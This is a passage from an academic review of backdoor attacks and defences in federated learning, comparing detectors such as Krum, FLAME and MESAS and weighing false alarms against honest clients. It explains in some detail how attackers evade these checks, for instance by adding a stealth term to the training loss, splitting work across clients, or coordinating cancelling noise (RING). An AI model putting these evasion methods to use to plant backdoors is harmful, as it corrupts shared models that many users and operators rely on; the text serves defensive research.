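Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker can make looking normal part of the training objective. The attacker adds a term to the loss, the number that training reduces, to penalise updates that would look unusual to the server. Krauß and Dmitrienko later designed MESAS to make it harder for attackers to balance this goal with their others.

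The principle applies to any detector whose score the attacker can calculate or approximate well, because the attacker can add that score to the training loss. Against a detector that compared each model's direction with that of the previous shared model, this method gave a more accurate backdoor than simply scaling the update, and the attacker's model looked less unusual. Against detectors that measured only the update's length, training without the extra term and then scaling the update up to the limit worked better.

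An attacker who controls several clients can also divide the work among them. In a word-prediction task with 100 clients per round, five malicious ones could send updates of normal length and still make the backdoor 50 per cent accurate.

These disguises did restrict the attacker. When the server limited updates to a norm of 15, five of the ten backdoors that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried needed a larger norm. The norm needed depended on the words involved, ranging from 26.7 to 89.5 in one set of examples, and was lowest for unusual trigger sentences with common target words. A limit can therefore rule out many backdoors and still leave an attacker some to choose from.

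Krum even helped the attacker in an experiment with 1,000 participants. Honest updates were widely scattered, so Krum was likely to select a malicious model close to the current shared one, even if the attacker controlled only a tiny fraction of participants. It would then adopt that model outright, whereas ordinary averaging would have diluted it.

### Seven defences against an attacker who sees everything

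Fenaux and colleagues assumed an attacker with the highest degree of knowledge, who knows the server's rule and settings, sees every honest update before sending any malicious ones, and coordinates all the malicious clients. For each defence, they looked for updates that carry as much of the backdoor as the defence lets through.

One study tested seven defences on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and recorded the smallest number of malicious clients needed to break each one. It appears to count a defence as broken when the backdoor succeeds at least half the time. The attack success rates in the table are percentages, averaged over three runs.

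| Defence | Fewest malicious clients | Attack success with that number | Attack success with eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.62 | 99.99 |
| Krum | 1 | 97.34 | 99.98 |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 90.49 | 99.97 |
| Further training on clean data | 1 | 87.47 | 98.70 |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.81 | 99.99 |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 99.81 | 99.98 |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.61 | 98.25 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.86 | 99.30 |

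Norm bounding shortens any update that exceeds a fixed length. Median of means averages the updates in small random groups and takes the median of those averages. Neither is designed to identify attackers, and further training on clean data aims to remove a backdoor already in the model. Only the results for Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics therefore show how well outlier detection works.

Against Krum, this attacker needed just one client and succeeded nearly as often as with no defence. Multi-Metrics did best, but four malicious clients were enough to defeat it, possibly because it averaged so few updates. In this experiment it kept the 30 per cent of clients with the lowest scores, which is six out of 20. If all four malicious updates are among those six, they make up two thirds of the average before any weighting. The attackers could improve their chances of being selected because Multi-Metrics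 scores clients relative to one another, so a malicious update can raise the scores of honest ones.

FLAME's result is less clear-cut because the backdoor succeeded only slightly more than half the time with two malicious clients. A somewhat stricter definition of a broken defence would have required more clients. The number needed also depends on the data and the task. When clients had non-identical data, the attacker needed four malicious clients against FLAME but only two against Multi-Metrics. On handwritten digits, the attacker needed eight against FLAME, possibly because the task is simple and the smaller network has less spare capacity for a hidden backdoor. Krum failed against a single malicious client each time.

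Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences and write in their introduction that these attacks break them, but they ran only seven of the attacks. Two of the six defences they didn't test combine several methods. For these two, they had already broken one component and saw no way for the other to compensate. Their reasoning is convincing for FoolsGold combined with Krum, because a lone attacker defeats Krum and FoolsGold is also weak against lone attackers.

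The remaining four are MARS, MASA, AlignIns and BART-FL (a detector that clusters compressed updates). The prediction that all four will fail as Krum and Multi-Metrics did is doubtful for MARS and MASA, because they examine how a model works rather than its distance from other models. Fenaux and colleagues make a similar prediction about MESAS, whose code is not public.

### Is this attacker too strong?

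Some researchers consider such tests unrealistic. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) examined combinations of an attacker's aims, knowledge and abilities, and found only two practical for real deployments. In one, the attacker poisons training data without seeing the model. In the other, it sees the shared model and edits its own updates during training. Neither attacker sees what honest clients send.

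Shejwalkar and colleagues also object to the number of attackers that studies assume. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have had to control 250 million devices to control 25 per cent of clients. By the same arithmetic, one client in 20 would be 50 million devices, whereas in a federation of 20 hospitals it would be one hospital. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make an attack unlikely in that setting too.

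They found that simple defences such as norm bounding were enough. With 1 per cent of clients malicious, accuracy usually fell by less than 1 per cent. However, they tested attacks meant to lower accuracy in general, which every honest client's update counteracts. A backdoor affects inputs that honest clients may not have, so their updates may do little to correct it. The finding that simple defences suffice may therefore not apply to backdoors, although the arithmetic about devices does.

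Fenaux and colleagues reply that security research should start from the worst case, as cryptography does. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand any attacker who knows less and has no other advantage, so the defender does not have to guess what future attackers will find out. The standard is not obviously too high, since some of the group's own combined defences met it in tests.

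However, a defence that fails against an attacker who sees everything may still hold against one who doesn't. The table therefore shows how few clients could be enough in the worst case, and a realistic attacker might need more. Fenaux and colleagues did not repeat the tests with less informed attackers, so their results don't show how much seeing the honest updates helped.

The comparison with cryptography is also imperfect, because Kerckhoffs's principle lets the opponent know everything except the key, while the attacker in these tests knows everything and most of the defences have no key. Kim and colleagues' detector tests clients' models on ten clean images, which act somewhat like a key. Kim and colleagues tried attackers who knew the detector and could adjust both the direction and the length of their updates. These attackers succeeded 0.37 per cent of the time without the images and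 94.91 per cent of the time with the exact images.

This result suggests that a detector can still work after its design is published if the server keeps a small part of it secret. The server could probably replace the images if they leaked, since three other random sets of ten worked about as well. But nobody has shown how well an attacker could do with a good set of similar images, whereas designers can usually say how much work it would take to guess a random cryptographic key.

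Other designers report that their defences withstand informed attackers. *FedLSG* (2026) defends models trained on graphs, such as networks of papers that cite one another. Optimising an attack against the whole defence made it succeed only slightly more often. *ProtegoFed* (2026) filters poisoned examples from the data that clients use to teach a language model to follow instructions. It assumes that a backdoor is an unusually simple link between many inputs and one output. An attacker can make the link more complicated, for example by having the same trigger lead to four different outputs, but according to the paper this makes the backdoor harder to implant.

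These results are encouraging but weaker than they look, because each defence's designers also designed the attacks on it and had little reason to try others once one had failed. *ProtegoFed* also assumes that attackers can change only their data, which excludes the direct control over updates that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used.

I accept the worst case as a standard for designing defences, but not as an estimate of how easily someone could attack a system in use today.

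### Triggers that look natural

Most tests use artificial triggers such as coloured squares, so natural triggers are a good test of unfamiliar attacks. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used an image-editing model to add realistic objects to photographs. In one task, a hair-colour classifier learned to label anyone wearing sunglasses as black-haired. In another, a classifier mistook a stop sign for a different sign when a small blue cap appeared above it. Two of the eight clients were malicious.

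The SABLE paper compared two ways of planting a backdoor with the same kind of trigger. Ordinary backdoor training does nothing to hide the update. SABLE, the paper's own method, also keeps the update close to the shared model and trains the network to separate clean and triggered versions of an image more clearly. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Server's rule | Hair colour, ordinary training | Hair colour, SABLE | Traffic signs, ordinary training | Traffic signs, SABLE |
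|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 77.2 | 81.3 | 96.6 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0 | 86.5 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1 | 84.5 | 63.4 | 98.4 |
| FLAME | 59.3 | 59.8 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| FilterFL | 62.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 | 90.0 |

Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. FilterFL, a 2025 defence, is designed to extract what each update adds to the model and exclude backdoors.

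The natural triggers often worked without disguise, but Multi-Krum reduced their success considerably. SABLE restored most or all of the lost success, but lowered main-task accuracy by about ten percentage points on hair colour and four on traffic signs. Herath and colleagues conclude that natural triggers alone "are not sufficient to reliably circumvent" such defences.

SABLE is adaptive only in a broad sense. It does not use the formula of any of the five rules, and needs only the general knowledge that servers treat updates far from the shared model as suspect. SABLE also affected FLAME less than it affected Multi-Krum, although on traffic signs FLAME did not stop even the undisguised attack.

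Herath and colleagues also conclude that tests with artificial patches substantially underestimate the threat, but their experiment can't establish this because it includes no artificial trigger for comparison. They do not report how often a clean model would make the same mistakes, which matters if sunglasses make hair colour harder to judge.

The small number of clients may have hurt FLAME in particular. With eight clients, its filter accepts only a group of at least five. If only two of the six honest clients have unusual data, the other four are too few to form that group, so any group the filter accepts must include an attacker or a client with unusual data.

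### Splitting a trigger or adding attackers

Another attack that is supposedly harder to defend against is the distributed backdoor, in which each malicious client trains on one piece of a trigger pattern and the attacker later uses the whole pattern. Researchers have reported since 2020 that splitting the trigger makes backdoors stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect, and designers of defences now routinely test against this attack.

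Lian and colleagues found a flaw in the original study. It compared four attackers who each had a piece of the trigger with a single attacker who had all of it, so both the trigger and the number of attackers changed. None of the 19 studies they reviewed compared split and whole triggers with the same attackers.

They made that comparison in an experiment of 875 training runs, mostly with 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. Replacing one attacker with four, all using the whole trigger, raised attack success by an average of 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points, depending on the task. With 14 attackers, the gain reached 83.4 points. With both versions tuned equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

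They also approximated the original study's setting, in which attackers send enlarged updates one after another. After 100 further rounds with only honest clients, the split trigger did 8.5 points better than a single attacker who had acted once, which matches the claimed advantage. But four attackers with the whole trigger did 22.8 points better than that single attacker. One attacker who acted four times came within 6.1 points of those four, so most of the advantage came from the extra malicious updates.

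Splitting the trigger did change what the model learned. When attackers trained on pieces, the best single piece typically achieved 86 per cent of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19 per cent when they trained on the whole trigger. If the whole trigger succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the best piece would succeed about 77 per cent of the time in a model trained on pieces and about 17 per cent in one trained on the whole trigger. In 19 of 60 models trained on pieces, one piece alone reached an attack success rate of at least 80 per cent, and none of the 60 needed all four pieces to reach it.

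Testing only with the whole trigger is therefore inadequate, because the model has learned several patterns, each of which an attacker could use alone. A repair might make the model ignore the full trigger but still respond to a piece of it, and the repair would pass the test. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers that used distributed backdoors in their experiments, and none had tested the pieces separately.

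In Lian and colleagues' own tests, this danger did not materialise. They repaired models with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it, and the pieces lost their effect along with the whole trigger. But the position of the pieces affected the result, even though nobody had chosen it to defeat the repair. With the pieces in the four corners of the image, the split backdoor still succeeded 58.4 per cent of the time after repair, compared with 35.4 per cent for the whole trigger in the same positions. The gap had been only 7.1 points before the repair, and they do not know why it widened.

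Filters, by contrast, were more effective against split triggers than whole ones. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum limited the attack success rate to 9.4 per cent for the whole trigger and 3.0 per cent for the split one, and FLAME to 27.7 and 8.8 per cent. These tests placed the pieces of the split trigger close together, which is where splitting helps attackers least. All the triggers were artificial patches, and the attackers did not adapt to the defences.

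### Novelty or adaptation

To separate novelty from adaptation, an experiment should change one and hold the other fixed. Several experiments come close to changing only adaptation. Kim and colleagues kept the detector but changed what the attackers knew about its test images, and the attacks went from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding. Herath and colleagues kept the triggers but changed how the attackers trained, which removed much of Multi-Krum's protection. MARS caught nearly every attack but did worse against one that its designers aimed at it.

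The evidence on whether unfamiliar attacks are harder to stop is mixed. Split triggers were easier to filter than whole ones but sometimes harder to repair. Natural triggers worked against several defences, but those experiments did not include artificial triggers for comparison, so we cannot tell whether being natural made them effective. MARS also detected a backdoor with a natural trigger. Unfamiliar attacks succeed when they happen to violate the detector's assumption about backdoors, but many of them don't violate it.

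The evidence mainly shows that these defences fail against attackers who adapt to them, not that they fail against new attacks in general. This offers a defender little reassurance, because some adaptation is easy. An attacker can keep an update close to the shared model without knowing about any particular detector, and anyone inventing a new attack is likely to do this.

Detectors also fail against familiar attacks. BadNets, an early attack, stamps a fixed patch on training images and makes no attempt to evade a defence. In tests by Kim and colleagues, it succeeded 99.07 per cent of the time against Multi-Krum and 99.89 per cent against Multi-Metrics. Multi-Krum limited attacks using scaled-up updates to a 0.44 per cent success rate, so it could still detect a very large outlier. The most likely explanation for its failure against BadNets is that the clients held very different data, which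 left honest updates so far apart that the malicious ones did not stand out.

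## Honest clients who look malicious, and privacy measures that hide attackers

Two hospitals that treat different patients will send different updates even if both are honest. The more clients' data differ, the wider the range of updates a server has to accept as normal. A strict cut-off then rejects honest clients with unusual data, while a looser one can let malicious updates through. Some privacy measures also make attacks harder to detect by hiding individual updates or adding noise to them.

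In the earlier example with ten clients, nine honest updates had norms between 0.8 and 1.4, and the server accepted anything up to 1.60. Suppose the clients' data differ more, so that the honest norms are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.6, and an attacker sends an update of norm 2.0. The median is then 1.3 and the MAD is 0.6. With the same cut-off of three MADs, the server accepts anything up to 3.1, so it accepts the attacker's update and rejects the honest one at 3.6. A cut-off strict enough to reject the attacker would also reject four of the nine honest clients, because their norms are at least as far from the median as the attacker's.

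### Detection as clients' data diverge

Researchers usually create such differences by dividing a dataset among simulated clients with a Dirichlet distribution, which sets how much of each class every client receives. Smaller values of its parameter $\alpha$ make clients less alike. *Coward* reports tests of FLAME at three values of $\alpha$, with ten clients per round, one of them malicious. Each cell shows the percentage of malicious updates that FLAME rejected, followed by the percentage of honest updates it rejected.

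| Dataset | $\alpha=0.9$ | $\alpha=0.6$ | $\alpha=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 100 / 22.0 | 97 / 22.3 | 9 / 32.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99 / 33.4 | 69 / 36.8 | 62 / 37.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 97 / 22.6 | 95 / 22.8 | 5 / 32.8 |

These percentages imply that FLAME rejected an average of three clients per round on handwritten characters and CIFAR-100, and four on CIFAR-10, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Only the proportion of malicious clients among them changed. Rejecting three clients at random would have caught the attacker 30 per cent of the time, so FLAME did worse than chance on two datasets when clients differed most.

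On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha=0.3$, the attacker's updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients, which helps to explain why detectors misjudged honest clients. They did so more often when a client's updates were long and varied a lot between rounds. Some honest clients also had large datasets dominated by a few classes, and losing large datasets harms training.

False alarms can also come from a detector's own rules. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) tested FLAME with 20 clients, four of them malicious. FLAME caught almost every attacker but also rejected 31 to 32 per cent of honest clients, both on simple digits and on photographs in 100 categories. The paper attributes these rejections to differences in the clients' data. However, FLAME's filter must accept a group of at least 11 of the 20 clients. If it accepts exactly 11, all of them honest, it rejects five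 of the 16 honest clients, or 31 per cent. The filter therefore seems to have accepted the smallest group its rules allowed. On the 100-category photographs, main-task accuracy was 56.75 per cent with FLAME and 69.75 per cent without a defence, though the noise FLAME adds may account for part of the loss.

The same defence can perform very differently at the same value of $\alpha$. Abacha and colleagues found that FLAME held attack success to about 2 per cent on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha=0.5$ and a fifth of clients malicious. Ding, Yang and Huang (2025) found in *FedDLAD* that attacks on FLAME succeeded 78.3 per cent of the time with the same dataset, $\alpha$ and share of attackers, though the two groups used different networks and numbers of clients. Ding, Yang and Huang also tested Krum, which limited attack success to 2.1 per cent but reduced main-task accuracy from 77.8 to 45.6 per cent.

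A Dirichlet division changes how many examples of each class a client has, but not what those examples look like. In practice, one hospital's scans may look different from another's because the two use different scanners. *DoBlock* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of difference by giving clients digits from four sources: two collections of handwriting, photographs of house numbers, and computer-generated images. The table shows main-task accuracy and attack success in per cent, averaged over the four sources.

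| Defence | Main-task accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.99 | 99.39 |
| Multi-Krum | 77.43 | 98.59 |
| FLAME | 76.15 | 95.87 |
| FoolsGold | 60.71 | 80.61 |
| AlignIns | 58.02 | 62.28 |
| MASA | 62.20 | 34.94 |

No existing defence in the comparison brought average attack success below 32 per cent, and the more effective ones also reduced accuracy the most. The loss varied by dataset. With AlignIns, accuracy fell from 97.81 to 90.53 per cent on one handwriting dataset and from 89.07 to 34.83 per cent on a dataset of house numbers.

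Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by having each client keep its own classifier, while the server combines only a small component that adjusts the style of the images. This kept attack success at 0.72 per cent and raised accuracy to 90.19 per cent. But each classifier learns only from its own client's examples, so the method seems best suited to clients with plenty of data.

### The cost of rejecting rare data

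Wang and colleagues showed in 2020 that rejecting unusual updates can be unfair to honest clients. They tested this with their edge-case backdoor, which makes a CIFAR-10 classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Ten of the 200 clients took part in each round. They gave pictures of Southwest planes to the attacker and to ten honest clients, and the honest clients labelled theirs correctly.

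Krum never selected an update from any of these 11 clients. Multi-Krum sometimes accepted updates from honest ones, but only when several of them took part in the same round. This is expected from a rule that favours updates with close neighbours, because an honest client with rare data looks acceptable only if similar clients are present.

The honest clients that Krum rejected were also the ones best placed to correct the backdoor. In a separate experiment, the attack weakened as honest clients held more of the correctly labelled pictures, although it was still fairly strong when they held half. By rejecting these clients, Krum loses their correction, which matters if an attacker gets past it. In the same paper, attackers who kept their updates close to the shared model did get past Krum.

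Wang and colleagues also measured how evenly the model's accuracy was spread across clients, using the ratio

$$\text{parity} = \frac{\text{lowest accuracy on any client's data}}{\text{highest accuracy on any client's data}}$$

If the model is 90 per cent accurate for the best-served client and 60 per cent accurate for the worst-served, the ratio of worst to best is 0.67. A ratio of 1 means the model is equally accurate for all clients.

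In this test, 90 clients each held an equal share of CIFAR-10 and took part in every round. One honest client also received 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from the airline WOW. For 50 rounds, the attacker tried to plant the Southwest backdoor. Krum kept the backdoor out, but it also rejected the client with the WOW planes. The model then classified those planes poorly, which lowered the parity ratio. With no defence, the ratio was higher, but the backdoor succeeded.

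Dividing the data evenly ensures that the extra pictures caused the difference, but it also makes the test harsh, because a client with 588 unusual pictures stands out more among clients with identical data than it would in a mixed group. Krum also uses only one update per round and ignores the other 89 clients. Most honest clients lose little when they are ignored, because the selected client's data are like theirs. Only the client with the WOW planes has pictures that no other client can supply.

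### When most flagged clients are honest

Even an apparently accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose two of 100 clients are malicious, and the detector catches 90 per cent of malicious clients but wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest ones. On average it flags 1.8 malicious clients and 9.8 honest ones, so about 84 per cent of the clients it flags are honest.

The share of flagged clients who are honest depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. At the error rates of Kim and colleagues' unlearning detector, which rejected only 1.65 per cent of honest clients, about 46 per cent of the flagged clients in this example would be honest. At the rates Abacha and colleagues measured for FLAME, 94 per cent would be honest. The tests of both detectors used a much higher share of attackers, so the error rates might differ if only 2 per cent of clients were malicious.

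The chance of missing at least one malicious update also grows with each round. If the two attackers take part in ten rounds, they submit 20 updates, and the probability of catching all of them is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent. But one missed update does not necessarily implant a backdoor. In one of Abacha and colleagues' tests, their detector missed 1 per cent of malicious updates, yet attack success stayed at about 2 per cent. They think a single missed update is too weak to have a lasting effect if the server catches the attacker in later rounds.

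This calculation treats errors as independent, which they probably are not. An honest client with unusual data will probably look unusual in every round, and an attacker who passes once can send a similar update again. A false-alarm rate of 10 per cent could mean that every honest client is excluded from one round in ten, or that one honest client in ten is excluded from every round. Permanent exclusion is worse, especially if no other client has similar data, because the model then never learns from data of that kind.

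The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the server responds. Ignoring one update does little harm if the client can try again in the next round. But if the server permanently expelled every client it flagged, and had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each honest client in each round, it would expel 88 per cent of honest clients within 20 rounds, assuming the errors were independent.

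### Giving rejected clients a second hearing

Some recent defences try to recover honest contributions after the first test. Ding, Yang and Huang call the loss of honest clients "benign exclusion" and the presence of attackers among the accepted clients an "insider threat". Their defence, FedDLAD, addresses both in three steps:

1. It scores how closely each client's model is connected to its neighbours, and divides clients into a trusted and an untrusted group.
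2. It examines every parameter separately and reverses the direction of values that lie far outside the middle half of the clients' values.
3. It averages the trusted updates and readmits those untrusted clients whose updates point in the most similar direction.

When clients had identically distributed data, the first step alone reduced attack success almost to zero. When their data distributions differed, attacks still succeeded 77.3 per cent of the time on average across three datasets. Adding the second step reduced this to just under 4 per cent, and adding the third raised main-task accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Readmission made the attack slightly more successful on one dataset and less successful on the other two, so it did not consistently weaken the defence.

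Most of the protection against attacks on non-identical data thus came from the second step, which corrects individual values without identifying malicious clients. Readmission favours clients who resemble the trusted group, so a client like the one with the WOW planes may stay excluded, and an attacker who imitates the group may be readmitted.

FedSurrogate, a defence by Abacha and colleagues, reduces the harm from false alarms by keeping part of a flagged client's update. It replaces only the layers where clients' updates differ most, using those of the most similar accepted client, and then gives the result less weight. It wrongly flagged between 1.1 and 9.1 per cent of honest clients. On CIFAR-10, its main-task accuracy was 87.65 per cent, compared with 83.30 per cent for FLAME, and attack success was about 1.8 per cent with both.

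FedSurrogate's results are good, but the paper's explanation is incomplete. The score used to readmit suspected clients is described as high for honest clients and low for attackers, yet the stated rules readmit suspects with low scores and demote trusted clients with high ones.

### Secure aggregation

Detectors that compare or inspect client models need access to each model individually. Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding individual updates from the server, since an update can reveal information about the client's data. In the most common method, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together.

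Suppose three clients want to submit the numbers 5, 7 and 40, and all arithmetic wraps round at 100, as on a clock with 100 hours. The first two clients share the mask 62, the first and third share 35, and the second and third share 88. They send:

- First client: $5+62+35=102$, which wraps round to 2.
- Second client: $7-62+88=33$.
- Third client: $40-35-88=-83$, which wraps round to 17.

The server adds 2, 33 and 17 and gets 52, the correct total of 5, 7 and 40. It cannot detect that the third client's unmasked value is far larger than the others. Practical systems use a fresh mask for every parameter. They also let the remaining clients reconstruct the masks of any client that drops out, because a mask cancels only if the values from both clients that share it arrive.

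Secure aggregation masks each client's update but leaves the total unchanged, so any backdoor in the total survives. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed that a single attacker could, by scaling up its update, implant a backdoor in a system that uses secure aggregation. Without the masking, a simple check of each update's length would have caught this attack.

### Testing groups and proving limits

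Zhang and colleagues test small groups of clients instead of individuals. In each round, their protocol assigns clients to groups at random and hides the assignment from them, so that attackers cannot coordinate by group. The server sees only the leading digits of each group's total, which limits what it learns about the members. It leaves out any group whose total is unusually large compared with the others.

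In experiments on CIFAR-10, the protocol completely prevented the backdoor in most cases when attackers were a small share of clients. It assumes that attackers must scale up their updates, and Zhang and colleagues support this assumption with preliminary experiments. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already shown that attackers can split the work among several clients and keep each update at a normal length. The protocol also needs a trusted party to check clients' identities, since an attacker with unlimited fake clients could fill whole groups.

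With group testing, a false alarm discards the updates of a whole group instead of one client. Correct alarms also discard honest updates. If 100 clients form ten groups of ten and two attackers are in different groups, rejecting both groups discards 18 honest updates. Smaller groups would reduce this loss and make an attacker easier to detect, but they would also reveal more about each member, and groups of one would remove secure aggregation entirely.

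Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes two systems, RoFL and ACORN, in which clients prove that their hidden updates stay within a length limit. *Armadillo* (2025), which combines secure aggregation with similar checks, acknowledges that more sophisticated attacks can evade length limits. It recommends them as a lightweight first defence against simple attacks, and cites a study in which attacks with scaled-up updates were almost stopped by a limit that 90 per cent of honest updates would meet. *ByzSFL* (2025) is more ambitious, using zero-knowledge proofs to combine robust aggregation with encrypted updates.

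According to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), clients can also prove that they carried out a training step correctly, though this takes them extra computation. Such a proof would prevent a client from editing its update after training, but a client that trains correctly on poisoned data could still give a valid proof.

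A detector could also run inside trusted hardware of the kind Google now uses, but it would still have to distinguish unusual honest clients from attackers.

### How privacy noise weakens a backdoor and hides it

Secure aggregation protects individual updates, but the finished model can still reveal something about the training data. Differential privacy limits this. A randomised training method $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $A$,

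$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2)\in A] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger privacy. If $\delta$ is negligible, one record can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely at $\varepsilon=1$ and 148 times as likely at $\varepsilon=5$.

In federated learning, clients can achieve this by limiting how much each training example affects the update, then adding random noise before sending it. Both steps also limit the effect of poisoned examples, but the guarantee above covers only a single record, and an attacker can poison hundreds.

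Li and colleagues measured the effect on handwritten digits, with six malicious clients among 30 and no other defence. When the attackers left out the required noise, the backdoor succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time at both $\varepsilon=5$ and $\varepsilon=1$. When they added it, the backdoor still succeeded 96.56 per cent of the time at $\varepsilon=5$ and 77.27 per cent at $\varepsilon=1$.

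A server can also add noise to the combined model. Wang and colleagues found that this could suppress their edge-case backdoor, but it lowered main-task accuracy. As the noise increased, accuracy fell more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on ordinary planes. Adding noise may therefore harm clients with rare data, as filtering does.

Noise that clients add to their own updates also makes those updates harder to compare. Suppose a model has one million parameters and two clients have updates of norm 1. The squared distance between the updates is 0 if they are identical and 4 if they point in opposite directions. If each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every parameter, the noise contributes about 5,000 to the squared distance. This amount varies by chance by about 7 from one pair to another, so the server cannot reliably detect a difference of 4.

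The model can still learn from noisy updates because independent noise partly cancels when the updates are averaged, while what they have in common remains. A backdoor shared by several attackers survives for the same reason. Li and colleagues found that, without noise, malicious updates lay closer to one another than to honest ones. When noise was added, the angles between all pairs of updates were close to 90 degrees and the distances overlapped.

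### RING

Li and colleagues first studied two simple attackers. One adds the required privacy noise, which hides the backdoor but weakens it, while the other skips the noise, which keeps the backdoor strong but may make it easier to detect. The researchers then designed an attack, RING, to keep the backdoor both hidden and strong. Each malicious update carries noise that resembles privacy noise, but the attackers coordinate the noise so that it cancels when the server combines their updates, as masks do in secure aggregation.

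A low attack success rate alone does not show that a detector works, because a detector that discards nearly every update will also discard the backdoored ones. Li and colleagues therefore also report the retention rate, which is the share of updates that pass the filter, for malicious and honest clients separately. The table shows their results on handwritten digits with six malicious clients among 30 and $\varepsilon=5$. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with the retention rates for malicious and honest updates in brackets, all in per cent. FreqFed, a 2024 defence, clusters updates by their main frequency components.

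| Defence | Attackers add noise | Attackers skip noise | RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.56 | 99.95 | 99.98 |
| DeepSight | 95.61 (100 / 100) | 10.66 (4 / 100) | 99.99 (100 / 99) |
| Multi-Krum | 77.49 (36 / 57) | 99.99 (98 / 42) | 100 (97 / 42) |
| FLAME | 69.25 (37 / 59) | 11.36 (2 / 70) | 99.99 (92 / 44) |
| MESAS | 79.60 (88 / 78) | 99.80 (89 / 95) | 98.12 (79 / 84) |
| FreqFed | 12.12 (7 / 69) | 100 (98 / 42) | 100 (85 / 46) |
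| FLShield | 82.19 (37 / 40) | 91.89 (45 / 44) | 99.96 (40 / 38) |

DeepSight and FLAME detected attackers who did not add noise to their updates, but Multi-Krum selected these attackers over honest clients. Multi-Krum selects updates that are close to others, and the attackers' updates were close together while noise had scattered the honest ones. Against RING, no defence kept a clearly smaller share of malicious updates than of honest ones, and three kept malicious updates at about twice the rate of honest ones.

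Across four datasets and all six defences, RING succeeded an average of 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for attackers who added the required noise and 51.9 per cent for those who skipped it. The RING attackers did not know which defence the server used, or whether it used one at all. They only needed to know how honest clients add noise, which every client must know to take part. Attackers therefore do not have to adapt RING to a particular detector, although Li and colleagues knew how the six defences worked when they designed it.

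The attack needs at least two malicious clients in the same round, and two may be too few because their noise must then be exactly opposite. Against MESAS on handwritten digits, attack success was 3.88 per cent with two attackers and 93.46 per cent with four. Results also depended on how the data differed between clients. On short text messages, FLAME favoured the malicious updates under one division of the data and detected them under another.

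RING also depends on honest clients adding enough noise. With less noise, at $\varepsilon=10$, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FreqFed all kept attack success on digits below 15 per cent. An operator could make detection easier by weakening privacy, but at this value one record can make an outcome 22,000 times as likely. Much stronger privacy, at $\varepsilon=0.5$, did not stop the attack in most settings, and main-task accuracy collapsed.

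### Countermeasures and their costs

A server can't reliably correct the detectors that accepted malicious updates more often than honest ones by reversing their decisions. Li and colleagues found that this bias disappeared when the clients' data followed a different distribution, and a server that can't see the data wouldn't know when to reverse the rule.

Another idea is to drop updates at random, so that the attackers' noise no longer cancels completely. In tests, this lowered attack success only slightly and main-task accuracy by more, because it also discarded honest updates.

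A deadline could exclude attackers because they need extra time to coordinate. Li and colleagues estimate that, with a mid-sized image model and a fast connection, an honest client would take about 5.9 seconds to train and communicate, and a malicious one about 6.7 seconds. A 6-second limit would separate them if all clients had the same hardware and connection. In a real federation, it would mostly exclude honest clients with slow devices, whose data might differ from everyone else's.

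The server could also add its own noise after combining the updates. Enough noise cut attack success on handwritten digits from 99.91 to 42.45 per cent, but it also cut main-task accuracy from 88.24 to 11.18 per cent, little better than guessing among ten digits. The clients' noise and the server's noise both distort the honest contributions, while the attackers' own noise has already cancelled out.

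If the server alone added noise, RING would have no client noise to imitate, and detectors could examine the updates before the server added noise to them. But clients would then have to trust the server with their unprotected updates.

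## What has been proved about detecting backdoors

Experiments can show that a detector fails against particular attacks, but ruling out every possible detector takes a proof. Researchers have proved several limits of this kind, and some results that favour the defender. The theorems differ in what the detector examines, what the attacker controls and how much computing power each side has. Some of the best-known theorems have little bearing on a server that screens clients' updates.

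### The best any test can do

Whatever statistic it uses, a test of a single update amounts to a set $R$ of updates that the server rejects. Let $P$ be the distribution of honest updates and $Q$ the distribution of malicious ones. The false-alarm rate is then $P(R)$ and the detection rate is $Q(R)$. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest gap that any set can produce, so

$$Q(R) - P(R) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_{A}\,\bigl|Q(A)-P(A)\bigr|$$

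No statistic, cut-off or amount of computing power can beat this limit. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) had already described how setting a server's rejection threshold to miss fewer attacks causes more false alarms, and vice versa. When the total variation distance is small, no threshold can keep both low.

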